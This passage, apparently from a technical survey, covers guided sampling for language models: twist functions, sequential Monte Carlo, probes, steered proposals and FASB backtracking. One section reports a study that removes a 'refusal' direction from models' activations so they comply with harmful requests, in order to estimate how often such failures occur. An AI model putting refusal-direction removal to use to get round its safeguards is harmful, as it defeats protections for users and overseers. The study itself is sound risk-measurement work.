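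The same holds at any length. When the twists are perfect, the recursion gives S(x_{1:t−1}) = ψ*(x_{1:t−1}), so the sampler draws x_t with probability p0(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · ψ*(x_{1:t}) / ψ*(x_{1:t−1}). When we multiply these probabilities over the whole text, all the twists cancel except the last, φ(x), and the first, Z. The product is p0(x)φ(x)/Z, which is the target distribution.

Now suppose the twist is useless and gives both first words a score of 0.5. The proposal then starts with "Tiny" 70% of the time, as the base model does. At the second step, texts that began with "Tiny" get a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the others get 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. With many particles, these weights restore the even split, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 1.4. With one particle, there is no other weight to compare with, so the review still starts with "Tiny" 70% of the time. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate)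 Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, proved more generally that one guided text, without further correction, can't get arbitrarily close to the target unless the twists are perfect.

### Learning a twist from finished texts

Most learned twists are small networks, or heads, that take as input the base model's hidden states, the activations it computes anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that a single linear layer added almost no computation but was too simple to fit the twist well. A three-layer network generally worked well and still took little computation next to the base model. A separate transformer roughly doubled the time per forward pass and wasn't always better. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that with a separate transformer, drawing from the twist-induced proposal takes two forward passes per token,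 one for the base model p0 and one for the twist ψ. For diffusion models, *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that twist heads took less than 5% of the base model's runtime, and sometimes as little as 0.5%.

The most direct way to train the head is regression on rollouts. A rollout is a completion that the base model writes from a partial text. The user scores the finished text and trains ψ to predict that score from the partial text, by minimising

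Σ_t (ψ(x_{1:t}) − φ(x_{1:T}))²

The average is the prediction that minimises squared error, so a flexible enough network trained on enough data learns ψ*. FUDGE (2021) does the same for pass-fail scorers with a classification loss. Every text from the base model supplies one example for each of its partial texts, so the data are easy to collect, but they provide little information about rare behaviours. If a partial text has a 2% chance of passing, eight rollouts from it all fail 85% of the time.

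A second approach trains ψ on the recursion. The user adjusts ψ until each value matches the average of the values one token later and the last value matches φ. The model can compute that average over the whole vocabulary, which removes the noise of random completions. But training passes information about the score backward from the end of the text, one token at a time, and errors in later values spread to earlier ones.

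Contrastive twist learning, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, compares partial texts from two sources. Let π_t be the distribution proportional to p0 · ψ at step t. The training minimises the sum over t of KL(σ(x_{1:t}) ‖ π_t(x_{1:t})), and its gradient at each step leads to this update direction:

(average of ∇ log ψ over partial texts from σ) − (average of ∇ log ψ over partial texts from π_t)

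The first term raises the twist on beginnings of target texts, and the second lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. When the two distributions agree, the terms cancel and learning stops. This direction of KL divergence heavily penalises a twist for giving low values to beginnings that are common in the target. This should make the particle filter less likely to delete good texts early.

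Texts from σ are hard to get, because sampling from σ is the original problem. If the behaviour isn't too rare, rejection sampling gives exact samples, and the user only has to do it once, during training. Otherwise the user draws a batch with the current twists and weights it by the true score. Early in training, this fails if no text in the batch passes, because every weight is then zero and the twist can't improve until a batch contains a text that passes. SIXO, an older method, also uses texts from σ but trains a classifier to distinguish their beginnings from those of the base model's texts. The classifier's odds that a beginning came from σ are proportional to the twist.

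### Probes as twists

A probe trained to predict a text's outcome from the model's hidden states is a twist function. FPCG, which picks among ten candidate sentences, uses a probe this way. Probes are quick to train and run, so their usefulness depends largely on how well they predict the outcome.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as they solved hard maths problems. They trained the main probe on partial solutions, each labelled by whether the final answer was correct. In theory, this training yields the optimal twist only if the hidden states that the probe reads keep all the relevant information in the text so far. The probe ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier that used only eleven surface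 features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model rechecked its work, did so 78% of the time on the smaller model and 77% on the larger.

The probe did worst on solutions ruined by a single step, which is where a particle filter most needs help. Subhnil and colleagues used repeated rollouts to find these solutions, which could still have succeeded until that step. On the larger model, the probe still gave 81% of them at least an even chance of being correct when it scored them at the end. None of the individual probes located the ruinous step better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the solution's length. The main probe also scored the ruined solutions higher than wrong solutions that had stayed recoverable, while a probe whose training included rollout success rates scored them lower. The hidden states therefore seem to hold more useful information than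 the main probe extracted, although the two probes differed in several ways besides their labels.

Accuracy measured across many prompts can also overstate a probe's value as a twist. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicted, before the model had written any code, whether its program would pass the tests. The probe's AUC, the chance of ranking a passing case above a failing one, was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length alone. That probe would be useless as a twist because all the particles share one prompt and would get the same score, though a user could use it to identify prompts that need more particles. A probe for resampling should be evaluated on whether it can rank different attempts at the same prompt.

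### Early experiments with reviews and stories

Zhao and colleagues tested twists on models that are very small by today's standards and on texts of 10 to 20 tokens, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Their way of measuring sampling error is still useful.

It relies on an estimate of Z that a particle filter produces as a by-product. If the filter resamples at every step, the estimate is the product of the average weights at each step, and its expected value is exactly Z. The logarithm of the estimate, however, is too low on average. For example, if Z = 0.42 and the estimate is 0.21 in half the runs and 0.63 in the other half, the average logarithm is −1.01, which is below log 0.42 = −0.87.

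For an upper bound, the user puts one exact target sample among the particles and keeps it at every resampling. This makes runs with high estimates more frequent, in proportion to the estimate. In the example, 0.63 comes up three quarters of the time and the average logarithm rises to −0.74. The gap between the two bounds, here 0.27, is at least as large as KL(q‖σ) + KL(σ‖q), where q is the distribution of the sampler's output. A small gap therefore proves that the sampler is accurate, but a large one is inconclusive because the bounds may be loose. Golowich and colleagues also object that the method can't compare SMC with unrelated methods such as best-of-N. And it needs an exact target sample, which takes a lot of computation to get when the behaviour is rare.

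The first experiment deliberately used a rare behaviour. TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model, had to continue "Once upon a time, there was a" with ten tokens that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts to find one such continuation, and importance sampling from the base model generally found none. SMC with learned twists and the base model as proposal got close to the target, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal did so with orders of magnitude fewer. With that proposal, resampling made no visible difference, because the twists had already guided the choice of each token and left little to correct.

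In the sentiment experiment, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this" with ten tokens, and the score was the probability a classifier gave to a one-star review. In the infilling experiment, TinyStories generated 15 tokens to lead into a given ten-token ending. The table shows how far, in nats, a single text from each proposal was from the target without resampling. PPO and DPG are reinforcement learning methods that train a proposal directly instead of a twist.

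| Training method | Sentiment: KL(q‖σ) | Sentiment: KL(σ‖q) | Infilling: KL(q‖σ) | Infilling: KL(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.9 | 8.9 |
| SIXO | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| Recursion | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| FUDGE | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.9 | 19.9 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.4 | 14.1 |

Contrastive learning was best for sentiment, though every method came fairly close to the target. Infilling was far harder because the text had to lead into one particular ending rather than take on a general tone. DPG was clearly best at infilling, partly because it directly uses exact target samples, which take no extra work to get in this task. If the model writes 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample for the ending formed by the last ten. Contrastive learning also needs several texts for each ending, so with equal batch sizes it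 trained on fewer endings. For sentiment, where exact samples take more work to get, contrastive learning did as well with approximate samples as with exact ones, while SIXO, DPG and the recursion method got worse.

The sample texts give a rough idea of coherence. In one infilling task, the ending began "others and make them feel safe". DPG's text before it ended with "Mia loved to help", while contrastive learning's ended with "Mia liked to", which made the sentence ungrammatical. For reviews, Zhao and colleagues sharpened the target until almost only texts with the requested star rating remained, and sampled 20 tokens with 500 particles. A two-star review began "I bought this throat raiser for combating dental caries." They attributed such oddities to GPT-2 Medium and, only from reading the reviews, judged the controlled ones more coherent than the uncontrolled ones. *Improving Constrained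 Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) later built on the same combination of learned twists and twist-induced proposal.

### How many particles the theory asks for

Golowich and colleagues derived how SMC's error depends on the twists when the particles come from the base model. Their bound uses two quantities.

- C_act is the most that a single token can raise the optimal twist, the largest value of ψ*(x_{1:t+1})/ψ*(x_{1:t}). It equals the token-level coverage ratio from rejection sampling.
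- C_χ² measures the error of the estimated twist. At each step, take the average of ψ/ψ* over partial texts from the target, multiply it by the average of ψ*/ψ, and subtract 1. C_χ² is a limit that this number never exceeds.

If a twist is three times its correct value everywhere, C_χ² = 0, because only relative values matter. If it is double its correct value on half of the target's partial texts and half its correct value on the rest, C_χ² = 1.25² − 1 ≈ 0.56.

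For texts of H steps and N particles, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is at most

√(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N)

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts, so it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose H = 32, C_act = 2 and the twists are perfect, so that C_χ² = 0. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then requires N ≥ 32² × 2 / 0.1² = 204,800 particles. With 32 particles, a typical number in practice, the bound is 8, which is above the maximum possible distance.

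Zhu and Lu proved a related result with a stricter condition on the twists. If every twist value is within a relative error of order 1/H of the average twist value one token later, SMC's computation grows as a power of H. Without useful intermediate guidance, it can grow exponentially. Small errors matter because they multiply. An error of 1% per step grows to a factor of 7 over 200 steps and about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, whereas an error of 1/H per step stays below a factor of 2.8 over H steps. The bound from Golowich and colleagues is easier to satisfy because it averages the twist's error over the target's texts, so large errors on a few texts do less harm.

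### Why perfect twists are not enough

Even with perfect twists, SMC from the base model makes a systematic error. Golowich and colleagues show this with texts made of 0s and 1s. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 doubles the final score. Under the target distribution, each token is therefore 1 with probability 2/3, independently of the others.

With a single particle, resampling has no alternatives to choose from, so the probability stays at 1/2. With two particles, it is 58.3%. If one particle draws a one and the other a zero, the weights correctly favour the one by 2 to 1. But if both draw a one, their weights are equal and the high score has no effect. Selection depends on relative weights, so a good draw counts for less when the others are also good.

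The shortfall per token is about 0.15/N. It is always in the same direction, so it accumulates over the text, and the total error grows in proportion to √H/N. Keeping that error small takes a constant multiple of √H particles, and √H is 100 for a text of 10,000 tokens. In this example, with H = 32, eight particles bring the error below 0.1, while the general bound requires well over 100,000. The bound must cover much worse cases, and Golowich and colleagues leave open how much tighter it could be.

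Their variant, SMC with rejection sampling, removes the competition. At each step it fills N places as follows:

1. Pick one of the current partial texts at random and extend it by one token from the base model.
2. Accept the longer text with probability ψ(new text) / (η · ψ(old text)), where η is at least as large as any such ratio of twists.
3. Repeat until N texts have passed.

All accepted texts have equal weight. Given the text so far, the new token follows p0 · ψ exactly, regardless of what the other particles have drawn, as it would under the twist-induced proposal. Partial texts with promising continuations are accepted more often and so leave more descendants, which has the same effect as resampling.

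The error is now at most (1/√N) times the sum over all steps of √χ², where χ² is the twist error at that step. With perfect twists, the error is zero even for one particle, and the method reduces to the token-level rejection described earlier. If χ² is 0.01 at each of 32 steps, 1,024 particles guarantee an error of at most 0.1, while ordinary SMC with C_act = 2 needs about 207,000 particles for the same guarantee. However, the method generates on the order of η tokens for each one it keeps, and the user has to know a safe value for η. The language-model experiments in the same paper used ordinary SMC, so the advantage is still theoretical.

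### The limit for methods that don't look ahead

Both versions of SMC choose their partial texts at step t using only the twist values up to that step. Golowich and colleagues proved that any such method needs more particles as texts get longer, even if every twist value is within a constant factor of its true value.

The proof builds texts in which the right choice for a token can be identified from the twist only later in the text. Before that point, the particles can all have the same token, which is often wrong, or be split between the options, which leaves fewer particles for the next such choice inside the same stretch of text. The proof nests these choices until no fixed number of particles is enough.

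The required number of particles is at least log H / (4 log log H), where H is the length of the text in tokens. This bound grows extremely slowly. For a text of 1,000 tokens it is 0.9, less than one particle, and the theorem applies only when H is large enough. The bound therefore places no practical limit on texts of ordinary length, but it may explain why looking ahead can help. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues' method, for example, writes short continuations of two candidate blocks before choosing between them.

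### Testing the theory on language models

Measuring sampling error requires knowing the target distribution, and Golowich and colleagues found a task where it is known. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, writes the opening of a story. The base distribution is the model's output under one prompt, and the target is its output under another, such as one that asks for the same story in the style of a news article. The score of a text is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt. The optimal twist is the same ratio for the partial text, and computing it takes two passes through the model.

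They then deliberately distorted the twists to favour the style of a third prompt early in the text, with the distortion fading to nothing by the last token. To measure the error, they compared each method's samples with true target samples, using the average log-probability that the model gives to each token under the base and target prompts.

Across 50 sets of prompts and 2 to 128 particles, SMC consistently had a lower error than importance sampling and best-of-N, and its error fell as the number of particles rose. Separate runs with 32 particles supported both parts of the bound. Sampling error increased with twist error when only twist quality varied, with a correlation of 0.81 in the main dataset, and increased with the distance between the base distribution and the target when the twists were perfect.

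The comparison with best-of-N is less informative than it looks. Best-of-N isn't designed to sample from the target distribution, so measuring closeness to that distribution puts it at a disadvantage. The measure is also lenient, because two quite different sets of stories can have the same average log-probabilities. The comparison with importance sampling is fairer, because both methods are designed to sample from the same target distribution.

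The results were different on maths problems. Golowich and colleagues used a small Qwen2.5 model to write the solutions and a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the twists, with 32 samples for both SMC and best-of-N. They ran each method 100 times per problem, which shows whether SMC lowers accuracy on some problems despite the higher average accuracy reported by Puri and colleagues. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the great majority of MATH500 problems, and the results on AIME were similar.

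They then varied how sharply the reward model separates good partial solutions from bad ones. On the ten MATH500 problems they examined, twists that matched the target less well often gave higher accuracy, the opposite of what the bound suggests. They argue that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively, but also remove some kinds of correct solution. Losing those makes the twist error very large but need not lower accuracy, because a maths problem needs only one correct answer. This seems to conflict with Entropic Particle Filtering, where flattening the early scores mostly raised accuracy. The two findings can both hold if scores are less reliable early in a solution than late, because Entropic Particle Filtering stops flattening them halfway through.

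Whether sharper twists help with steering depends on which of these cases the task resembles. A user who wants one cheerful review doesn't need every kind of cheerful review to appear at its proper rate, so sharper twists might help there too. But a sharper twist also gives the scorer's mistakes more influence, and there is no answer key for a review that could show when the scorer has rated a text too highly.

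## Drawing particles from a steered model

The twist-induced proposal guides the choice of each token, but it needs a network that scores every possible next token. A steering vector also pushes the model towards the behaviour, and it takes much less work to make. The user can therefore draw particles from the steered model and use importance weights to correct the distortion that steering causes.

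### How the weights cancel the steering

Let q be the steered model at strength α. The particle filter's weights already include the correction p0/q for each token, so a finished text x ends up with the weight p0(x)φ(x)/q(x). Since the steered model writes x with probability q(x), the average weight that x contributes is

q(x) · p0(x)φ(x)/q(x) = p0(x)φ(x)

This is the target distribution σ up to the constant Z. The steering strength α doesn't appear in it, so changing α affects only how many particles the user needs for a good approximation.

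Suppose 1,000 particles have reached "The room was". With invented probabilities for two possible next words, the correction works like this at two strengths:

| Next word | Base probability | Moderate steering: particles × weight | Strong steering: particles × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| lovely | 10% | 400 × 0.25 = 100 | 700 × 0.143 = 100 |
| fine | 20% | 100 × 2 = 200 | 20 × 10 = 200 |

The totals are the same at both strengths and match the base model's ratio of 1 to 2. But with only 20 particles, strong steering produces no "fine" in 67% of runs. When one does appear, its weight is 70 times that of a "lovely".

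The same correction protects coherence. If steering makes a looping text 1,000 times more probable than under the base model, the correction divides that text's weight by 1,000.

The table omits the twist, ψ. Without it, if the scorer rates only finished texts, the weights halfway through contain just the correction, so resampling returns the particles to the base model's proportions and wastes the steering. If ψ is 0.06 after "lovely" and 0.01 after "fine", the totals become 6 and 2, and "lovely" gets three times as many copies as "fine".

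### How many particles the correction needs

The number of draws that importance sampling needs grows exponentially with KL(σ‖q), the divergence of the target from the proposal. Loula and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis for this result. If the divergence is 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token text has a divergence of 10 nats, and plain importance sampling needs on the order of e^10, or about 22,000, draws. Resampling every 20 tokens splits the text into ten blocks of about 1 nat each, which reduces the exponential factor for each block to e^1, or about 2.7.

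Three particles would still not be enough, because the calculation assumes perfect twists, and any error in them adds to the mismatch that each block must correct. The calculation also ignores the errors that build up over ten rounds of resampling and the loss of variety when particles share an ancestor. In addition, the divergence is rarely spread evenly. If one block has 4 of the 10 nats, that block alone needs about 55 draws.

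The base model is often a better proposal than the steered model. If 2% of its samples pass, the target is only 3.9 nats from it, and about 50 draws are enough. A steered model with a divergence of 10 nats needs far more. To match the base model over 200 tokens, the steered model would have to stay within 0.02 nats per token of the target. At 0.05 nats per token, it needs fewer draws only for behaviours that the base model produces less than about once in 22,000 samples. With weaker or gated steering, the behaviour need not be as rare, because more tokens stay close to the base model.

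Raising the pass rate is therefore not enough. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the sampling error for a pass-fail test into two parts. One depends on r, the share of the proposal's texts that pass. The other depends on χ², which measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different passing texts and is zero if it multiplies them all by the same factor. Rearranging their formula gives the effective sample size of N independent drafts:

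ESS ≈ N · r / (1 + χ²)

With invented values and 1,000 drafts, the trade-off looks like this:

| Proposal | Pass rate r | χ² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 0 | 20 |
| Mild steering | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| Moderate steering | 50% | 9 | 50 |
| Strong steering | 90% | 50 | 18 |

With strong steering, nearly every draft passes, but the method still performs slightly worse than no steering because most of the drafts are cheerful in ways the base model's drafts would rarely be.

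### Tests on language models

No published experiment seems to have combined particles from an activation-steered language model with corrected weights, resampling and a measure of coherence. Two studies from 2026 tested steered proposals with corrected weights but without resampling. Both estimated how often a model does something rare, so they measured the accuracy of those estimates and not the quality of the text.

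Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often five safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. They made each model less likely to refuse by removing part of the activations' component along a "refusal" direction. Stronger steering produced more harmful answers but also more variable weights, so they added two ways to keep the proposal close to the base model:

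- Mixing draws each token from a blend of the steered and base distributions.
- Switching uses the steered model for the first few tokens and the base model for the rest, so only the first few tokens need a correction.

They chose the strength, the blend and the switching point together, using 10% of the 313 requests to find the setting closest to the target. The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For every model, the chosen setting had a lower error than the fixed strengths they tried. The comparison is weakest for the rarest behaviours, because 10,000 samples contain on average only one example of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

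Angell and colleagues also tested two traits, flattery and making up facts, on harmless questions. An answer counted only if a judge model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, which is a simple way to include coherence in the score φ. Steered sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer trait.

Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, such as the appearance of one particular word, and compared steering with a proposal made by fine-tuning the model's weights. They used 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. The fine-tuned proposal needed about 1,100 texts to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million.

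Steering vectors did worse as the texts got longer. Vectors found by trial and selection gave substantial gains at 10 tokens but no measurable gain at 50. Vectors trained by gradient descent did better, but lost more of their advantage than fine-tuning did when the estimate had to be more precise. These results fit the theory, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token and a fixed vector can't adapt to the context. Angell and colleagues may have avoided the problem because a refusal depends largely on how an answer opens. A cheerful tone has to last for the whole text, so it is more like the harder case of longer texts.

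Yang and colleagues also tried resampling, but with particles from the unsteered model. They guided the resampling with short look-ahead continuations, and across ten rare words the method was on average only 0.87 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Repeated resampling had left the particles with just a few different openings. Steering might help by supplying more promising openings, but this experiment is a reason not to expect resampling to make up for a poor proposal distribution.

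### The second pass

To compute p0/q, the user must also run the unsteered model on every text. This is faster than generating the text, because the unsteered model only reads existing tokens and can process a whole block in one pass. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, a text from the fine-tuned proposal took 10–14% more time than an ordinary one, including the correction. They scored whole texts, so a particle filter that computes weights every 20 tokens would take somewhat longer.

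Memory is a larger concern. The unsteered model needs its own cache of keys and values, since steering changes the activations from which the model computes them. Steering doesn't affect the earlier layers, so the steered and unsteered models can share the cache for those. With steering after layer 15 of a 32-layer model, only the upper 17 layers need a second cache. Each resampling step then has to copy both caches along with the text.

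### Truncated sampling

Many programs don't draw from a model's full distribution. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total of, say, 90%. The correction fails if this removes a token from the steered model's distribution that has a nonzero probability under the target. In the table of next words, strong steering gives "fine" a probability of 2%, so top-p sampling could easily exclude it. No particle would then contain "fine", and reweighting couldn't restore it because weights apply only to texts that were drawn.

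*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that the proposal may assign a text zero probability only if the target does too. The simplest way to meet it is to draw from the steered model's full distribution. Alternatively, the user can truncate the base model, treat the result as p0, and let the steered model choose only among the remaining tokens. This changes the target slightly but keeps out the strangest words. Mixing the base model into the steered model also meets the condition. With 10% base model in the mixture, every token keeps at least a tenth of its base probability, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 10.

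The weights must also use the probabilities the program sampled from. If the program truncates the distribution or changes the temperature but computes q from the original probabilities, the weights are wrong even when every necessary token can still be sampled.

### When no particle is good

If steering is so strong that every particle has collapsed into a loop, resampling just gives the least bad loop the most copies. The effective sample size may not reveal this. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when the samples miss a large part of the target distribution.

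The average final weight is a better check because it estimates Z, the fraction of unsteered drafts that would pass the test. Suppose 2% of a few hundred unsteered drafts pass, but repeated steered runs give an estimate near 0.01%. The steered particles are then missing most of the target, and the user should lower the steering strength. For very rare behaviours, this comparison would need too many unsteered drafts.

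### Keeping the steered model as the reference

The user can also leave out the correction and resample steered texts on a coherence score c alone. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, a 2026 paper on particle filtering without a reliable answer checker, points out that the ratio of probabilities disappears from the weight when the model that writes the text is also the reference. No second pass is necessary, and the target becomes

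q(x) · c(x), rescaled to add up to 1

This target is much easier to reach. If 30% of the steered model's texts pass a coherence test, the divergence is −log 0.3, or 1.2 nats, and three or four drafts are enough on average. But the target now changes with the steering strength α, and any fault that the coherence scorer misses stays in the output. The steered summary that praised Finnair is an example, since it was fluent but false. The corrected method would penalise such a summary if the base model assigned it a low probability.

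Selecting for coherence can select against the steered behaviour. Suppose half of the steered texts sound like a pirate, and 20% of those are coherent, compared with 80% of the rest. Keeping only the coherent texts lowers the share that sound like a pirate from 50% to 20%. The score should therefore measure both the behaviour and coherence.

Wei and colleagues applied a coherence limit to steering settings instead of individual texts. For their *Typhoon* installation, they discarded settings whose passages fell below a minimum average coherence, then picked eight that ranged from calm to storm. Steering the middle layers at high strength controlled the weather best, but high strengths also reduced coherence. A setting can meet the minimum average and still produce some incoherent passages.

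Raising p0/q to a power β between 0 and 1 makes the correction partial, with a target proportional to q^(1−β) · p0^β · c. In the simplified theory of steering, blending next-token probabilities this way is equivalent to lowering the strength from α to (1 − β)α. Partial correction of whole texts should therefore act much like weaker steering, which the user could get without a second pass.

### SMC over two models

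Chan and colleagues study how to sample from a combination of several models, or of one model under several prompts. The blend of q and p0 is a special case of such a combination. Chan and colleagues did not test activation steering, but their results show why it matters whether the combination applies to whole texts or to one token at a time.

One example used GPT-2 to find endings that were probable after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the two next-token distributions at each step favoured endings such as "a great guy", because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of whole endings favoured "Carl Sagan". Across 200 endings, the whole-text scores correlated at 0.96 with the model's probabilities under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with 0.09 for the token-level scores. Guidance in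 output space also combines distributions one token at a time, so it can be distorted in the same way.

Their method uses the token-level combination as the proposal and corrects it with importance weights and resampling. They used ten particles to combine pairs of prompts on database queries, maths problems, word sorting, JSON documents and multiple-choice questions. The combination was generally more accurate than the better of the two prompts, except on multiple-choice questions. Taking the product or the minimum of the two probabilities did better than averaging them. Averaging can't beat the better prompt in expectation, because its expected accuracy is the average of the two. With the product and the minimum, accuracy was mostly higher when the approximation to the whole-text target was closer.

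The minimum could suit steering, since a text would have to be probable under both the steered and base models. But Chan and colleagues tested it only on tasks with checkable answers, so its effect on open-ended text is unknown.

### Guided proposals in diffusion models

Guided proposals with SMC correction have had more success in diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or other continuous data over many small steps. Guidance pushes the sample towards the wanted result at each step, much as a steering vector does at each token.

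In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) guided a climate model towards extreme heat and drought in the Pacific Northwest. They proved that the corrected estimate of an event's probability is right on average whatever guidance is used, so poor guidance only makes the estimate noisier. For events with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the method was 9 to 1,413 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

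*Specificity-Aware Diffusion Steering via Variance-Reduced Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies guidance away from unwanted content, including in images. Without an explicit target, such guidance can also remove good samples that resemble the unwanted ones. The method defines a target first, then adjusts the guidance during generation to keep the weights even. It removed unwanted content more effectively than standard methods, with less distortion of the rest and less weight collapse. *Potential-Guided Particle Steering for Negation-Constrained Dexterous Grasping* (2026) also combines a guided proposal with resampling, to plan how a robot hand should grip an object.

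These gains may not carry over to text. In the sampler that Subedi and colleagues use, each step adds Gaussian noise, and guidance shifts only its mean. If d is the shift in units of the noise's standard deviation and ε is the noise drawn, the logarithm of p/q for that step is

−½‖d‖² − d·ε

The program already has both quantities, so the correction doesn't require a second run of the network. The guidance also adapts to each unfinished sample, and later steps can still alter every part of that sample. A token, by contrast, is a discrete choice that can change the weight by a large factor, and a particle filter can't revise it.

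Text diffusion models have similar trouble. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that designing proposals for them remains difficult, and notes that basic SMC can leave a few particles with nearly all the weight. Since these models don't write from left to right, the difficulty probably comes at least partly from the discrete tokens.

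## Stepping back when a detector fires

A particle filter can drop a text that has gone wrong only if it has a better one to copy, whereas backtracking needs only one text. In the simplest version, a detector scores the text as the model writes it. When the score passes a threshold, the program deletes the latest tokens and has the model generate them again.

### How FASB works

FASB (Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking) combines a gate, a steering vector and backtracking. Cheng, Gan and colleagues designed it mainly to make answers more truthful (*Steering When Necessary*, 2025). It acts on attention heads, the parts of each layer that collect information from earlier tokens.

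For each head, they train a probe on answers labelled true or false. The probe reads the head's activation x at the last token and outputs p = sigmoid(θ · x), the probability that the answer is true. They keep the 24 heads with the most accurate probes, and each probe's weights θ double as that head's steering vector. Generation then runs as follows:

1. Generate a token without steering.
2. From the tenth token onwards, compute the deviation d, which is the average of 1 − p over the 24 heads.
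3. If d is at most the threshold β, go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, delete the last s tokens (10 in the tests) and set the strength to r = α · d.
5. Generate the rest of the answer with rθ added to each selected head's output, without any further checks.

Suppose there are only three heads, and after token 14 their probes give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The deviation is 0.6, the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. With β = 0.5 and α = 60, FASB keeps the first four tokens and regenerates the rest at strength 36. That strength stays fixed, whereas the gates described earlier reset theirs at every token. Detection takes little computation because the model has already produced the activations.

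### What the TruthfulQA results show

Cheng and colleagues tested FASB on LLaMA2-7B-chat with the TruthfulQA questions. Two judge models rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score is the share rated true multiplied by the share rated informative.

| Method | True (%) | Informative (%) | True × Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.83 | 99.51 | 66.50 |
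| Fixed steering of every answer | 94.49 | 80.55 | 76.11 |
| FASB | 93.88 | 85.81 | 80.56 |
| FASB at fixed strength | – | – | 82.08 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | – | – | 72.55 |
| FASB without backtracking | – | – | 62.11 |

On this measure, backtracking mattered far more than adaptive strength. Removing backtracking lowered the score by 18 points, while using a fixed strength raised it by 1.5, which is probably noise. Thresholds of 0, 0.2 and 0.3 should all trigger a step back almost immediately, yet they scored 78.16, 73.98 and 78.17. Adaptive strength did help on multiple-choice questions, where it raised accuracy on one measure from 42.96% to 48.71%, but there the model only scores pre-written answers.

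FASB also probably stepped back in nearly every answer at β = 0.4, the threshold behind the 80.56 result. It did so in 407 answers, and because the evaluation used two-fold cross-validation on 817 questions, that count is probably out of about 409. In 304 cases, the detector fired within the first ten tokens. Checks start at the tenth token, so FASB then deleted everything and started again with steering on. Most of its advantage over fixed steering therefore can't come from leaving good answers alone. It may come from the choice of steering strength, or from the few opening tokens that some answers kept.

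Going back further than ten tokens worked slightly better. A version that returned to the first token whenever the detector fired scored 81.60, and one that finished the answer before checking it and starting again scored 81.96. The ten-token step saves computation but doesn't improve the answers.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that excessive intervention caused the sharp drop in the main score at β = 0.6, to 63.29. Their own rule points the other way, because a higher threshold makes FASB intervene less. Their counts confirm this:

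| Threshold β | Tokens 0–10 | Tokens 10–20 | Tokens 20–50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 304 | 94 | 9 | 407 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 159 | 75 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 109 | 222 | 352 |

Raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 removed only 12% of the interventions, but it tripled the number that came after token 20. By then, a short answer has usually made its claim, and stepping back ten tokens may not reach that claim. Late detection is therefore more likely than the drop in interventions to explain any worse results at 0.6.

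The fall in informativeness from 99.51% to 85.81% is harder to interpret. Informativeness was 84.35% at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, where FASB should rarely intervene. It was also 84.35% at a threshold (β) of 0.4 when the steering strength (α) was only 2 or 5, and it rose to 93.88% at strengths of 35 and 45. Steering this rare or weak should have left informativeness close to the original 99.51%, so the FASB runs probably differed from the unsteered run in some other way, such as the prompt or the length limit. If so, the fair baseline is about 55 rather than 66.50. FASB without backtracking, at 62.11, would then beat no steering, although Cheng and colleagues take its low score as evidence that late steering does harm.

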